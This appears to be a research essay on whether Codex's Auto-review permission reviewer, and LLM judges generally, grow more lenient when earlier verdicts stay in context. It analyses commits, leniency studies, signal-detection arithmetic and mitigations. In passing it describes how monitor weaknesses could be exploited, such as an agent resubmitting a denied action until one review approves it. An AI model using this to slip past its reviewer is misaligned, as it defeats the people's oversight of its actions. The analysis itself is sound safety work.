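The first version, dated March 7, 2026, started a new reviewer for each request. On March 16, OpenAI began reusing one review session, which saved startup time and made better use of prompt caching. Prompt caching stores the model's processing of a text and reuses it when a later request begins with the same text. OpenAI cleared the session's history before each review so that earlier decisions "do not leak into later approvals", and added an automated test to check this.

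OpenAI reversed this within four days. OpenAI's *Add guardian follow-up reminder (#15262)*, published on March 20, includes a sample of what the reviewer reads on its second request. The sample still contains the first request, followed by the reviewer's answer, which gives a risk level of "low", a risk score of 5 out of 100 and a written rationale. The automated test now checks that the earlier rationale appears. Neither commit message explains the reversal.

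The March 20 change also inserted a reminder between the old verdict and the new request. It instructs the reviewer to use prior reviews "as context, not binding precedent", to follow the workspace's policy, and to treat a rejected action as authorized if a user explicitly approves it after learning of its concrete risks.

Later changes made the reviewer depend more on its history:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Earlier reviews available to the reviewer |
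|---|---|---|
| March 7 | First version | None |
| March 16 | One session reused, history cleared each time | None |
| By March 20 | History kept, reminder added | Earlier requests, verdicts and rationales |
| April 10 | Follow-up requests carry only the new part of the transcript | The same, and the session now also holds the older transcript |
| September 3 | History preserved when Codex condenses, restarts or copies a session | The same, for the life of the session |

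*Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), a post on an independent Codex blog, describes the April change. Before that, Codex sent the whole conversation at every review. Now it sends only what is new, but sends the full transcript again if it has condensed the conversation or the user has rolled it back.

The September release, version 0.153.0, fixed bugs that had made the reviewer lose its history partway through a session. *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (2026) explains that condensing the conversation had sometimes led the reviewer to reconsider actions it had already refused. Subagents, the helpers that Codex starts for parts of a task, keep separate review histories. If a user undoes part of a conversation, Codex removes the matching reviews, so approvals for the undone work no longer apply.

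OpenAI was still extending the practice in November. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a change titled "Reuse Guardian reviewer history for direct reviews" above the entry for version 0.169.1, released on November 18.

### Precedent or a fresh look

Cost and speed are the most obvious reasons to keep the history. Suppose Codex adds ten transcript entries between reviews. Ignoring OpenAI's cap on transcript length, resending everything each time would mean sending 12,750 entries over 50 reviews, while sending only the new ones would mean sending 500. OpenAI's *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets* makes a similar point about Codex requests in general: treating each request as independent became more expensive as conversations grew.

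This argument supports keeping the transcript more than keeping the verdicts. The March 16 version already reused cached text without showing the reviewer any earlier decision. Codex could in principle keep the transcript and delete the verdicts, but that would conflict with the project's engineering rules. OpenAI's *code-review-context* (2026) tells contributors to build up a model's context step by step, never to rewrite it, and to avoid frequent changes that prevent the reuse of cached text.

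Consistency is a better reason to keep the verdicts themselves. Suppose the reviewer misses 9.7 percent of overeager actions, as in OpenAI's test, and each miss is pure chance. An agent that submitted the same overeager action three times to a reviewer with no memory would have a 26 percent chance of getting it approved at least once. A reviewer that can read its earlier refusal is more likely to refuse again. Pure chance is an extreme assumption, since a model may well miss the same actions every time. However, Claude Code's classifier did give different verdicts on identical actions between runs.

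The history also helps the reviewer interpret later messages from the user, such as "yes, go ahead, I know it deletes the backups," because it shows what the reviewer refused and why. OpenAI has since added a more direct way for users to approve a denied action. A user can pick a recently denied action from a list and approve it for one retry, and Codex marks that exact action as approved. The retry still goes through Auto-review, which can deny it again.

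The case for independence is that a reviewer that remembers its earlier decisions may repeat its mistakes. For example, it might approve sending a log file to an outside server because it fails to notice customers' names in the file. When Codex asks to send a similar file, a reviewer could notice the names with or without a history, but one with a history also has its own written rationale for approving. Memory can make both right and wrong verdicts more likely to recur, and because this reviewer approves about 99 percent of requests, most of the verdicts it remembers are approvals.

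Independent verdicts are also easier to evaluate. If the reviewer's answer depends only on the transcript and the request, testing it on single cases shows how it will behave at any point in a session. Those tests may show only how it handles the first request if earlier verdicts also affect its answer. Trębacz and colleagues do not report how many earlier reviews, if any, were in the reviewer's context when it denied 90.3 percent of the overeager cases.

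OpenAI's reminder is a compromise between the two positions and uses legal terms. A court must follow a binding precedent in similar cases, while a persuasive one only informs its decision. The sentence about following the workspace's policy may matter more than the one about precedent, because it directs the reviewer back to a written standard instead of to its last decision. OpenAI has not published a comparison of verdicts with and without the reminder, so its effect is unknown.

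Codex's reviewer often can't examine the reasons for its earlier decisions, as a court can when it departs from a precedent, because since April OpenAI has let it answer low-risk requests with only "allow". In later reviews, it can see from these answers how often it approved requests, but not why.

### The fiftieth request

At OpenAI's internal rates, Codex makes 50 requests in about 700 actions, so only long sessions get that far. By its fiftieth request the reviewer has given 49 verdicts. If each has a 99 percent chance of being an approval, independently of the rest, the probabilities are:

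- no denials: 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.61
- exactly one denial: 49 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 0.30

So the reviewer has approved 48 or 49 of the 49 earlier requests about 91 percent of the time. Real denials probably cluster, because an agent whose request is denied may try something similar next. At the same overall denial rate, clustering would leave even more sessions with no denials.

OpenAI also documents a circuit breaker in Codex that interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. This stops an agent that keeps attempting actions the reviewer denies, but it also means that a long record within one turn always consists mostly of approvals. The documentation describes no comparable check after a long run of approvals, such as a second opinion from a reviewer with an empty history.

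The reviewer may not have all 49 verdicts in their original wording. When Codex condenses a long conversation, some reviewer models get the condensed version as their history while others get the retained records, according to *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.5 & alpha.6* (2026). A summary could weaken the influence of past approvals by dropping them, or strengthen it by reducing them to a statement that similar actions were fine.

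Keeping earlier decisions creates the conditions for normalization of deviance, but this doesn't establish that the reviewer becomes more lenient. Whether its standard shifts has to be measured. A record of approvals can also be useful evidence about a project, for instance that its tests always contact a certain server.

### A test that would settle it

OpenAI has not published denial rates by the number of earlier reviews. It could probably calculate them from its records, because each review since April has had its own identifier that can be linked to its session. Users can do a smaller count themselves from Auto-review's transcripts, which Codex saves on their computers by default.

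A falling denial rate would still be hard to interpret, because the reviewer could deny fewer requests without changing its standard. Codex receives a rationale with each denial and may learn within the session to request safer actions. Users may also grant more permissions as the work goes on.

Replaying the same requests would remove this problem. An experimenter would take requests from late in real sessions, add some known violations, and submit each one to the reviewer twice, once with its full history and once with only the earlier verdicts removed. Any consistent difference would come from those verdicts. Repeating the comparison after 1, 10 and 50 approvals would show whether the effect builds up, and repeating it without the results of approved commands would show whether the absence of harm contributes to it.

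An experimenter would need roughly 700 violations in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 85 percent in the share of violations caught, or fewer if the analysis used the pairing. With ordinary traffic, detecting a drop in the denial rate from 1 to 0.5 percent would require about 4,700 reviews at each point in the session, and the result would still not show how many of the lost denials had been false alarms.

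## Judges that have just given a run of verdicts or been shown an earlier score

Researchers have run tests close to that replay on LLM judges. They give a model the same item twice, once in a fresh context and once after a run of earlier verdicts or next to an earlier score, and compare the answers. The items are code samples, forum comments and short essays rather than an agent's commands, but the judges, like Codex's reviewer, are general-purpose language models.

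### How earlier verdicts can act as examples

A language model produces a verdict by assigning a probability to each possible next word, given everything in its context, including any earlier verdicts. Through in-context learning, it can pick up from those verdicts how common each answer is, so after ten approvals it may treat approval as the usual answer. It can also pick up how strict the standard is. If several of the ten approved items were borderline, it may infer that borderline items pass, which is closer to what happened at NASA.

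*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) showed that GPT-3 and similar models, given a few labeled examples, favored the label that appeared most often (majority-label bias) and labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias). *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) explains the first bias through attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of its context. Each earlier label gets a weight that depends on how closely its position matches the current one, and the weights sum to one. If ten earlier items resemble the new one equally and nine are labeled "approve", that label gets nine tenths of the weight. When the researchers deleted one example, attention to its label fell and attention to the other label rose. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) still treats majority-label bias as a problem.

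Context can also push a judge the other way. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment on threshold priming, in which Chen and colleagues placed relevant or irrelevant documents before a fixed set of target documents. They found contrast effects, in which a target looks worse after good documents and better after bad ones. A judge with this bias would become stricter after a run of approvals. *B-score*, a 2025 paper, shows a similar tendency on questions with no right answer. When asked for a random number, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70 percent of the time, but it spread its choices almost evenly when it could read its earlier answers. On easy questions it kept giving the same answer.

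In-context learning therefore makes a drift toward approval possible without guaranteeing it, and the direction has to come from measurement.

### The same item after 5 to 50 verdicts

The largest direct test is Temkit (2026), *AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"). It tested 12 models on yes-or-no questions in three domains: whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. "Yes" means approval in all three. Each domain had 21 test items, of which seven were clearly good, seven borderline and seven clearly bad.

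The models judged each item in a fresh context and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers. In some of these histories, 90 percent of the answers were "no", in others 90 percent were "yes", and in the rest the answers were split evenly. The experiment ran each combination ten times and collected 84,088 responses. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, which runs on a laptop, to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

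Temkit measured the influence of a history with a bias score:

BS = P(r\* | history) − P(r\* | no history)

Here r\* is the target answer, and each probability is the share of the ten runs that gave it. The target is "yes" for the mostly-"yes" histories and "no" for both the mostly-"no" and the balanced ones. A positive score means the target answer became more common.

The average score was −0.054, or about five percentage points. This is a small standardized effect (Cohen's d, the average divided by the standard deviation, was −0.17). The typical answer still changed in 15.3 percent of the combinations of model, item and history.

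Models' answers shifted more than twice as much on items they were uncertain about as on items they answered consistently. Temkit measured uncertainty by how a model's ten fresh answers to an item divided. Where they split more evenly than about eight to two, d was −0.36, and where all ten agreed, it was −0.15. Larger models usually shifted less than small ones from the same company. GPT-4.1 Nano had a d of −0.34, while GPT-5.2 had −0.17, the same as Claude Opus 4.6. The effect was statistically significant in ten of the 12 models, but in one of those, Qwen3 4B, it went in the opposite direction.

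On the same items, the mostly-"no" histories moved the answers by an average of 16.9 points, ignoring direction, which is 1.52 times the 11.1-point average for the mostly-"yes" histories.

### Which way the judges moved

Temkit interprets the negative average as a pull toward "no", with mostly-"no" histories making models reject more. The formula implies the opposite. A negative score for a mostly-"no" history means that "no" became less common:

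| History | Bias score | Change in approvals, by the formula | Change in approvals, as Temkit describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points | −11.3 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | +10.1 points | −10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points | +5.3 points |

Other results in the same paper support the formula. An appendix lists five forum comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected in all ten fresh runs and approved in all ten runs after a mostly-"no" history. One was "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" In a separate experiment on the code samples, Temkit recorded the probability that the first word of the answer would be "yes". That probability averaged 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B in a fresh context, and every kind of history raised it. On the same samples, mostly-"no" histories produced bias scores between −0.32 and −0.39,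 which can't be falls in approval because approval started too low to fall that far.

If the formula is right, every kind of history made the judges more lenient on average, and a record of rejections did so more than a record of approvals. The judges would then meet the condition on direction but fail the one on cause, because the presence of earlier verdicts, rather than past acceptance, seems to have made them more lenient. On this reading, a mostly-"yes" history lowered approvals by about 5 points compared with an evenly split one. On Temkit's own reading, it raised them by about 15 points, which would be substantial evidence that past approvals lead to more approvals. The published averages support the first reading better, but recounting the raw answers as plain "yes" and "no" would show which is right.

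The headline average is hard to use on either reading because it combines scores for "yes" with scores for "no". The three histories average about +9 points when the formula counts them as changes in approval.

Temkit also tested whether a history must contain verdicts to have an effect, by replacing the 50 evaluations with 50 answered trivia questions, such as the capital of France, for two models. On code samples, the evenly split verdicts had produced scores of −0.30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.45 for Llama 3.2 3B. The trivia produced −0.05 for Nano, which was not distinguishable from zero, and −0.18 for Llama. Most of the shift therefore came from earlier judging rather than from the length of the conversation.

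### Whether the effect builds up

The accumulation condition is more clearly unmet. Across the main experiment, 50 turns of history had the same effect as 5, and the correlation between length and bias score was −0.001. Temkit did not test histories of one to four turns, so the effect may reach its full size after a single verdict. An overseer that loosens its standards this way would do so within its first few decisions and then stop, whereas NASA kept loosening its limits for years.

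One exception is that the evenly split histories showed a slight but statistically significant growth with length. Another comes from the experiment on first-word probabilities, where Llama 3.2 3B's probability of "yes" rose between 5 and 50 turns by another 0.13 after mostly-"yes" histories and 0.04 after mostly-"no" ones. GPT-4.1 Nano showed no clear change. Llama's result is the closest the study comes to showing that the effect of approvals accumulates, but it comes from one small model and 21 code samples.

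The position of the skewed verdicts made no difference either. Temkit placed five skewed turns at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-turn history that was otherwise evenly split, and the bias scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38. This is weak evidence that position doesn't matter in general, because 50 evenly split turns alone gave the same two models an average score of about −0.38 on the same samples. The five skewed turns may have had no effect in any position.

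The study has other limits. All 63 test items were Temkit's own, and five outside annotators often disagreed about which code samples were clear and which were borderline. About 7 percent of the answers, many of which began with phrases like "This depends on", could not be read as "yes" or "no", and these were more common in fresh contexts. The effect stays negative however these answers are counted, but d could be anywhere from about −0.03 to −0.32.

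The histories also contained only correct verdicts, with good code approved and bad code rejected. None included a case where the model had approved something doubtful and nothing had gone wrong. Temkit's experiment shows how judges respond to a lopsided record, which is only part of what an overseer like Codex's reviewer might face.

### Many items in one prompt

Companies that grade text in bulk often put many items into a single prompt to save money. The model then writes its verdicts one after another, with its earlier verdicts still in its context. Xie and Alanwar tested this with five open-weight models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged 2,000 online comments for harm, 2,000 students' answers for correctness and 2,000 reviews for their star rating, first one at a time and then in batches of 25.

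Shuffling the items into different random batches changed 11 to 22 percent of the decisions on comments and answers. Trivial edits to the prompt, such as renaming the items, changed 4 to 8 percent. Star ratings, an easy task for these models, hardly changed. Four larger models, of 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6 to 15 percent of their decisions on comments and answers.

To find out how much of this came from the earlier verdicts, Xie and Alanwar stopped a model just before it judged a target item and edited what it had written so far. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7 to 23 percent of decisions, and replacing only the texts of the other items changed 9 to 26 percent. Because a decision can change in either direction, these figures show that earlier verdicts matter but not that they make a judge more lenient.

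The overall flag rates do show leniency in some models. Gemma-4 flagged 49 percent of comments when it judged them alone and 31 percent in batches, and Granite's rate fell from 59 to 43 percent. Neither became worse at telling harmful comments from harmless ones. Xie and Alanwar measured this with AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Gemma-4's AUROC was 0.827 alone and 0.835 in batches, which correspond to d′ values of about 1.33 and 1.38 under the standard model of signal detection theory. Its criterion for flagging comments rose while its discrimination barely changed, as normalization of deviance predicts.

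The cause is different, though, because the batches were random mixtures and Gemma-4 became more lenient without a run of approvals to learn from. Temkit's evenly split histories had a similar effect, if the formula is right about their direction. Not every judge became more lenient in batches. GLM-4 flagged 48 percent with or without batching, and Qwen3-4B flagged slightly more in batches. An operator who checked only accuracy would have missed these shifts.

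Here too, most of the changes in verdicts appeared even in small batches. With five items in a prompt, 9 to 16 percent of decisions differed from those made when items were judged one at a time, and with fifty items, 12 to 23 percent did.

### An earlier score attached to the item

A judge can also see an earlier verdict on the item it is judging. This happens when a company sends a rejected draft back for revision and the next judge receives the new draft along with the old score. People in this position tend to anchor, meaning they start from the number they were given and adjust too little.

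Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, attempted 192,000 evaluations, of which 185,271 gave a usable score. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, five of each. Every text appeared under three conditions:

- with no information about earlier evaluations
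- with a note that it was a revision
- with a note that gave the revision status, the attempt number and a prior score

The researchers drew the prior score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it contained no information about the text. The table compares the full note with no note. The middle column gives Cohen's d, which is largest for Llama-3.2-3B because that model's scores vary little.

| Model | Change in average score | Cohen's d | Change in share of texts passing |
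|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −0.44 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.67 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.25 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.71 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.51 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.18 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.09 | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.02 | +4.2 points |

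Llama-3.1-8B was the only model whose score change was indistinguishable from zero. Scores fell by an average of 0.34 points for factual answers, 0.32 for summaries and 0.28 for creative writing, but only 0.05 for code reviews. Temkit found the largest effect on code and smaller ones elsewhere, so neither study supports a general rule about which kinds of judgment are safe.

Part of the fall may have nothing to do with the prior score. On one creative text, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no note, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 with the full note. Its scores for that text were almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, though, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. The full note also added an attempt number, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the prior score from that of the rest of the note.

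Every earlier score in the experiment was a failing one, which is the more serious limit for the question of leniency. The experiment shows that an earlier rejection can make a judge stricter, but it does not test whether an earlier pass makes a judge more lenient, as anchoring would predict.

In a second, more relevant experiment, Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 messages from a company's compliance system, which people had labeled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had got about half of them right. GPT-4.1 reviewed the 222 messages the classifier got wrong. It corrected 21.6 percent of them when it couldn't see the classifier's label, but only 11.3 percent when it could.

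The correct label for each of the other 219 messages was "drifting" or "prohibited". The researchers attached one of the two wrong labels to each at random, so about half should have carried a false "compliant". GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent, and it adopted the wrong label for 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without one. In some of those 17 cases, it may have passed a violation because an earlier judge had supposedly passed it, but the published figures don't separate these from cases in which the false label was "drifting" or "prohibited". Even a clear result would only show the effect of a single earlier verdict on the same message, which is closer to the mistaken consent that misled Claude Code's classifier than to a standard that loosens from case to case.

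An operator is unlikely to detect such influence by reading a judge's explanations. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash by having them choose the better of two answers with invented labels. On explanatory questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when its label dated it to 2025 and the other's to 1950, and 42 percent of the time when the labels were swapped. The judges' explanations never mentioned the labels and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. If earlier approvals swayed Codex's reviewer in the same way, its written rationales might not show it.

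### Would the effect feed on itself?

A small bias could still matter if it compounded. Each approval would make the next one more likely, which would tilt the record further, until the overseer approved everything. A simple calculation shows how strong the influence of the record would have to be. Let a be the probability that an overseer approves the next item, and h the share of approvals in its history:

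a = a₀ + k(h − 0.5)

Here a₀ is the probability of approval after a history split evenly between approvals and rejections, and k is the strength of the feedback. If k were 1, the probability of approval would be 100 percentage points higher after a history of only approvals than after a history of only rejections.

Take Temkit's average of about five points and suppose, generously, that all of it is a pull toward the majority answer. A history with 90 percent approvals lies 0.4 above an even split, so k = 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125. Let a₀ be 0.60. With 60 percent approvals in its history, the overseer approves the next item with probability 0.60 + 0.125 × 0.10 = 0.6125. Once the history has caught up with that rate, the probability becomes 0.6141, and further rounds barely change it. It settles where the approval rate equals the share of approvals in the history:

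a = 0.5 + (a₀ − 0.5) ÷ (1 − k) = 0.5 + 0.10 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 0.614

The feedback adds 1.4 percentage points and then stops. Other values of k give:

| k | Basis | Approval rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | Mostly-"yes" against mostly-"no" histories, by the formula | 59.3% |
| 0.125 | Average bias score | 61.4% |
| 0.21 | Mostly-"yes" against mostly-"no" histories, as Temkit describes them | 62.7% |
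| 0.50 | Hypothetical | 70% |
| 0.80 | Hypothetical | 100% |

This overseer would end up approving everything only if k reached 0.8, almost four times the highest estimate from the data. If k were 1 or more, no intermediate approval rate would be stable. Doubling k from 0.125 to 0.25, to allow for the stronger effect on uncertain items, gives an approval rate of 63.3 percent, which is still a modest offset.

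The straight-line relation is an assumption, since Temkit tested only three mixtures of verdicts. It can't hold when approval rates are near 0 or 100 percent, as those of permission reviewers are. A better assumption is that the history shifts the log-odds of approval, ln(a ÷ (1 − a)), by b(h − 0.5). To match a k of 0.125 at an approval rate of 60 percent, b must be about 0.52.

If a reviewer would wrongly approve a violation 10 percent of the time after an evenly split record, it would approve it 12.5 percent of the time after a record with 99 percent approvals, like the one Codex's reviewer typically accumulates. A company might well care about a quarter more misses. But the increase would hardly affect the record, because violations are rare and the record consists almost entirely of approvals anyway. In this version of the calculation, a self-sustaining slide would require b to exceed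 4, nearly eight times the estimate.

Both versions treat every approval as equal, so they would fail if approving a borderline item shifted the standard more than approving a harmless one. None of these experiments measured whether it does.

### Fresh contexts and mixed batches

A judge that starts each item in a fresh context never reads its earlier verdicts, so they can't influence it. Temkit's main recommendation is to do this when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. Xie and Alanwar reach the same conclusion for ambiguous items.

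The usual objection to giving each item a separate prompt is cost, because the instructions have to be sent with every item. Caching removes much of that cost. Xie and Alanwar give the input cost of a single item as cS + L, where S is the length of the instructions, L is the length of the item, and c is the fraction of the normal price that a provider charges for cached text. In a batch of k items without caching, the cost per item is S ÷ k + L. With 2,000 tokens of instructions, 200 tokens per item and cached text at a tenth of the price, a separate prompt costs as much as 400 full-price tokens per item. A batch of 25 costs 280 per item, or 208 with caching, and a batch of five without caching costs 600. Separate prompts can therefore cost less than small batches if the instructions come before the item and are long enough for the provider to cache.

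When it is impractical to judge every item in a fresh context, Temkit suggests doing so only for the items a model is unsure about. This leaves some unstable verdicts unprotected, since Xie and Alanwar found that a model's verdicts on items it was sure about when it judged them alone still changed 6 to 21 percent of the time between batches.

The other suggestion is to mix items that should pass with items that should fail, so that no run of identical verdicts forms. Temkit tested this by having three models judge all 21 items of a domain in one conversation, with their own earlier answers as the history. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7 to 100 percent. A judge with no memory would have shown much the same rise, because the items were getting worse. When good and bad items alternated, there was no trend over the conversation.

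But mixing did not restore the verdicts the models gave in fresh contexts. The average bias score was −0.116 in the mixed order and −0.015 in the sorted one, although opposite shifts may have canceled out in the sorted order. In the main experiment, evenly split histories moved answers almost as far as mostly-"no" ones. Mixing may prevent a trend, but the judge still seems to apply a different standard than it does in a fresh context. Averaging over many mixtures does not solve the problem either. When Xie and Alanwar took the majority verdict from 15 random batches, it still differed from the single-item verdict on 8 to 18 percent of items.

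Mixing would hardly be practical for a live reviewer anyway. An agent's requests arrive in the order the work produces them, and nearly all are acceptable, so an operator would have to insert made-up violations to balance the record.

Instructions to ignore the past have a mixed record. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried a warning to disregard earlier scores and a demand for step-by-step analysis, both with GPT-4.1. They tested one summary and the 219 compliance messages with false labels:

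| Added instruction | Change in the summary's score caused by the note | Change in accuracy on messages caused by the false label | Correct verdicts that switched to the false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | −7.8 points | 10.2% |
| Step-by-step analysis | −0.63 | −5.5 points | 13.4% |
| Warning | −0.46 | 0.0 points | 4.3% |

The warning removed the average loss of accuracy on the messages but didn't help with the summary. Step-by-step analysis lowered the summary's score further and had no clear benefit for the messages. OpenAI's reminder to treat prior reviews as context rather than binding precedent is a similar instruction, and these results don't justify assuming it works without testing it on Codex's own requests. Leaving the old score out of the prompt is more reliable when the workflow allows it.

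Some context does help a judge. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, showed GPT-5.4 one scored reference example before each grading task, and its accuracy rose from 71.7 percent to between 72 and 74 percent. The benefit disappeared when they averaged eight scores for each answer. A fixed example is also safer than a running record of past verdicts, because the operator chooses it and it doesn't change as the judge approves more items.

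A permission reviewer can't judge each case without the history, as an essay grader can, because it needs the user's earlier messages and its own refusals. Its earlier approvals could be deleted, but that might not remove their influence. The surrounding texts swayed Xie and Alanwar's judges about as much as the earlier verdicts did, and a transcript in which fifty risky commands ran without trouble still shows that someone approved them.

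## A verifier that has already seen an audit and a repair

In many automated checking systems, a model finds a fault in one piece of work, the same model or another repairs it, and the checker moves on to the next piece with that exchange still in its context. Codex's reviewer is in a similar position after it denies a request and the agent returns with a safer one. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) measured how one such exchange affects the next verdict of LLM judges that check mathematical solutions for errors.

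### One finished audit in the context

The solutions come from the benchmark *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Twelve open-weight models solved problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, and experts marked the first wrong step in each solution. The benchmark includes only solutions on which three of at most five experts agreed, which excluded about 30 percent.

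Mazaheri and Mazaheri took 929 solutions that the experts had found correct throughout and 929 that contained an error, with the same mix of sources in both sets. A flag on a faulty solution counted as a detection even if the model named the wrong step. The runs with an earlier exchange used 465 of the correct solutions. Each model judged every solution eight times with some randomness, so the experiment could register a small change in how often it flagged a solution, such as three times out of eight instead of four.

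In the earlier exchange, the model audited a solution to a different problem, was told "Now produce the corrected solution", and wrote one. The researchers had each model produce 50 of these exchanges in advance and reused them unchanged.

The problem, the solution, the instructions and the required answer format all came after the exchange and were identical, character for character. This precaution matters because a request for a repair can itself change a verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that GPT-4o rejected 26.2 percent of the correct programs in one benchmark when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73.2 percent when the same answer also had to explain and fix any fault. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiment, the repair was already finished, and the model only had to give a verdict on something else.

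As a second precaution, the researchers used filler exchanges, in which the model restated a problem in its own words without solving it. They matched each filler in length to the audit exchange it replaced. If having any earlier conversation were enough to make a model more lenient, the filler would make it more lenient too.

They also phrased the final request in five ways, including "Audit the solution now" and "Report your audit of the solver's work", in case the result depended on one wording. With three models, this gave 15 combinations.

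### Fewer false alarms

The audit and repair lowered the false-alarm rate in all 15 combinations, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the filler, a relative drop of 9 to 25 percent.

| Model | False-alarm rate with no earlier exchange | Change against the filler, main wording | Range over five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% | −4.0 points | −2.8 to −4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% | −3.6 points | −3.6 to −6.4 |
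| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% | −8.8 points | −6.3 to −11.5 |

The filler alone had no measurable effect on two of the models and raised Qwen3.6-27B's false-alarm rate by 1.6 points. The content of the audit exchange, not the extra text, therefore caused the fall.

For comparison, the researchers explicitly encouraged leniency in a separate test by telling the models that such solutions very rarely contain subtle errors and that reviewers get more criticism for false alarms than for misses. False alarms fell by 13.9 points for Ministral, 4.1 for Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The last drop was not distinguishable from zero, so one finished audit had a clearer effect on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B than explicit encouragement to be lenient.

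The audit and the repair both contributed to the drop in false alarms. When the model restated its audit instead of repairing the solution, false alarms were still lower than with the filler, and the difference was statistically significant in 12 of the 15 combinations. Replacing the restatement with a repair lowered them further in 10 of the 15.

### Criterion and discrimination

The faulty solutions make it possible to tell whether the verifiers became more lenient or better at their job. Ministral's rates at the main wording show how the calculation works. With no earlier exchange, it flagged 96.9 percent of faulty solutions and 69.1 percent of correct ones:

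d′ = z(0.969) − z(0.691) = 1.87 − 0.50 = 1.37

c = −½ [1.87 + 0.50] ≈ −1.18

After an audit and repair, it flagged 95.7 percent of faulty solutions and 62.6 percent of correct ones:

d′ = z(0.957) − z(0.626) = 1.72 − 0.32 = 1.40

c = −½ [1.72 + 0.32] = −1.02

The criterion rose by 0.16 and the discrimination by only 0.03. The negative values mean that Ministral was still quick to flag, only less so than before. The same calculation for all three models gives:

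| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.8% → 90.5% | 18.5% → 15.7% | 2.23 → 2.32 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.1% → 88.5% | 23.2% → 19.7% | 2.02 → 2.05 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 96.9% → 95.7% | 69.1% → 62.6% | 1.37 → 1.40 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

Detection fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points. The criterion rose in all 15 combinations across the five wordings. In 13 of them, the rise was still significant after the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each result when a study tests many at once. No change in d′ was significant after the correction.

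This doesn't prove that discrimination stayed the same. d′ and the criterion are calculated from the same two z-values, but the criterion uses half their sum. Its margin of error is therefore half as wide, which makes a change in it easier to detect. The estimated change in d′ was positive in 13 of the 15 combinations. For Qwen3.6-27B with the main wording, d′ rose by more than the criterion did.

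Some of that rise may come from the formula, which assumes that the evidence varies as much among violations as among acceptable items. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found unequal variation in three small open-weight models answering factual questions. With discrimination held constant, z(H) changed by only 0.5 to 0.85 for each unit of change in z(F), so raising the criterion would increase the calculated d′ without any improvement in discrimination. If verifiers resemble those models, a change of criterion alone could produce the table's ratios for Ministral (about 0.84) and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (about 0.72). It wouldn't explain Qwen3.6-27B's ratio of about 0.16, although that model's detection rate changed too little to measure the ratio well.

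Other prompt changes also mainly affect the criterion. *Represented but misread* (November 2026) examined prompts that stated how common one answer was. It reports that the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where answers were not already at an extreme, while d′ shifted reliably in three of them.

### Leniency after finding an error

The simplest explanation is that verdicts follow the tone of the history, so a model that has just written "correct" tends to write it again. The ordinary exchanges couldn't rule this out for the Qwen models, because 88 and 86 percent of their audits had found nothing wrong.

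Mazaheri and Mazaheri therefore used a second set of exchanges in which the solutions really were faulty and the model was supposed to report an error and correct it. If verdicts followed the tone, false alarms should have risen. On Ministral, they fell 4.1 to 5.9 points further than with the ordinary exchanges, and the difference remained significant after statistical correction at all five wordings.

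Ministral's ordinary exchanges support the same conclusion. In 33 of the 50, it had reported an error in a correct solution. After those exchanges, its false-alarm rate was 10.3 points lower than with no exchange. After the other 17, in which it had found no error, the rate didn't measurably change.

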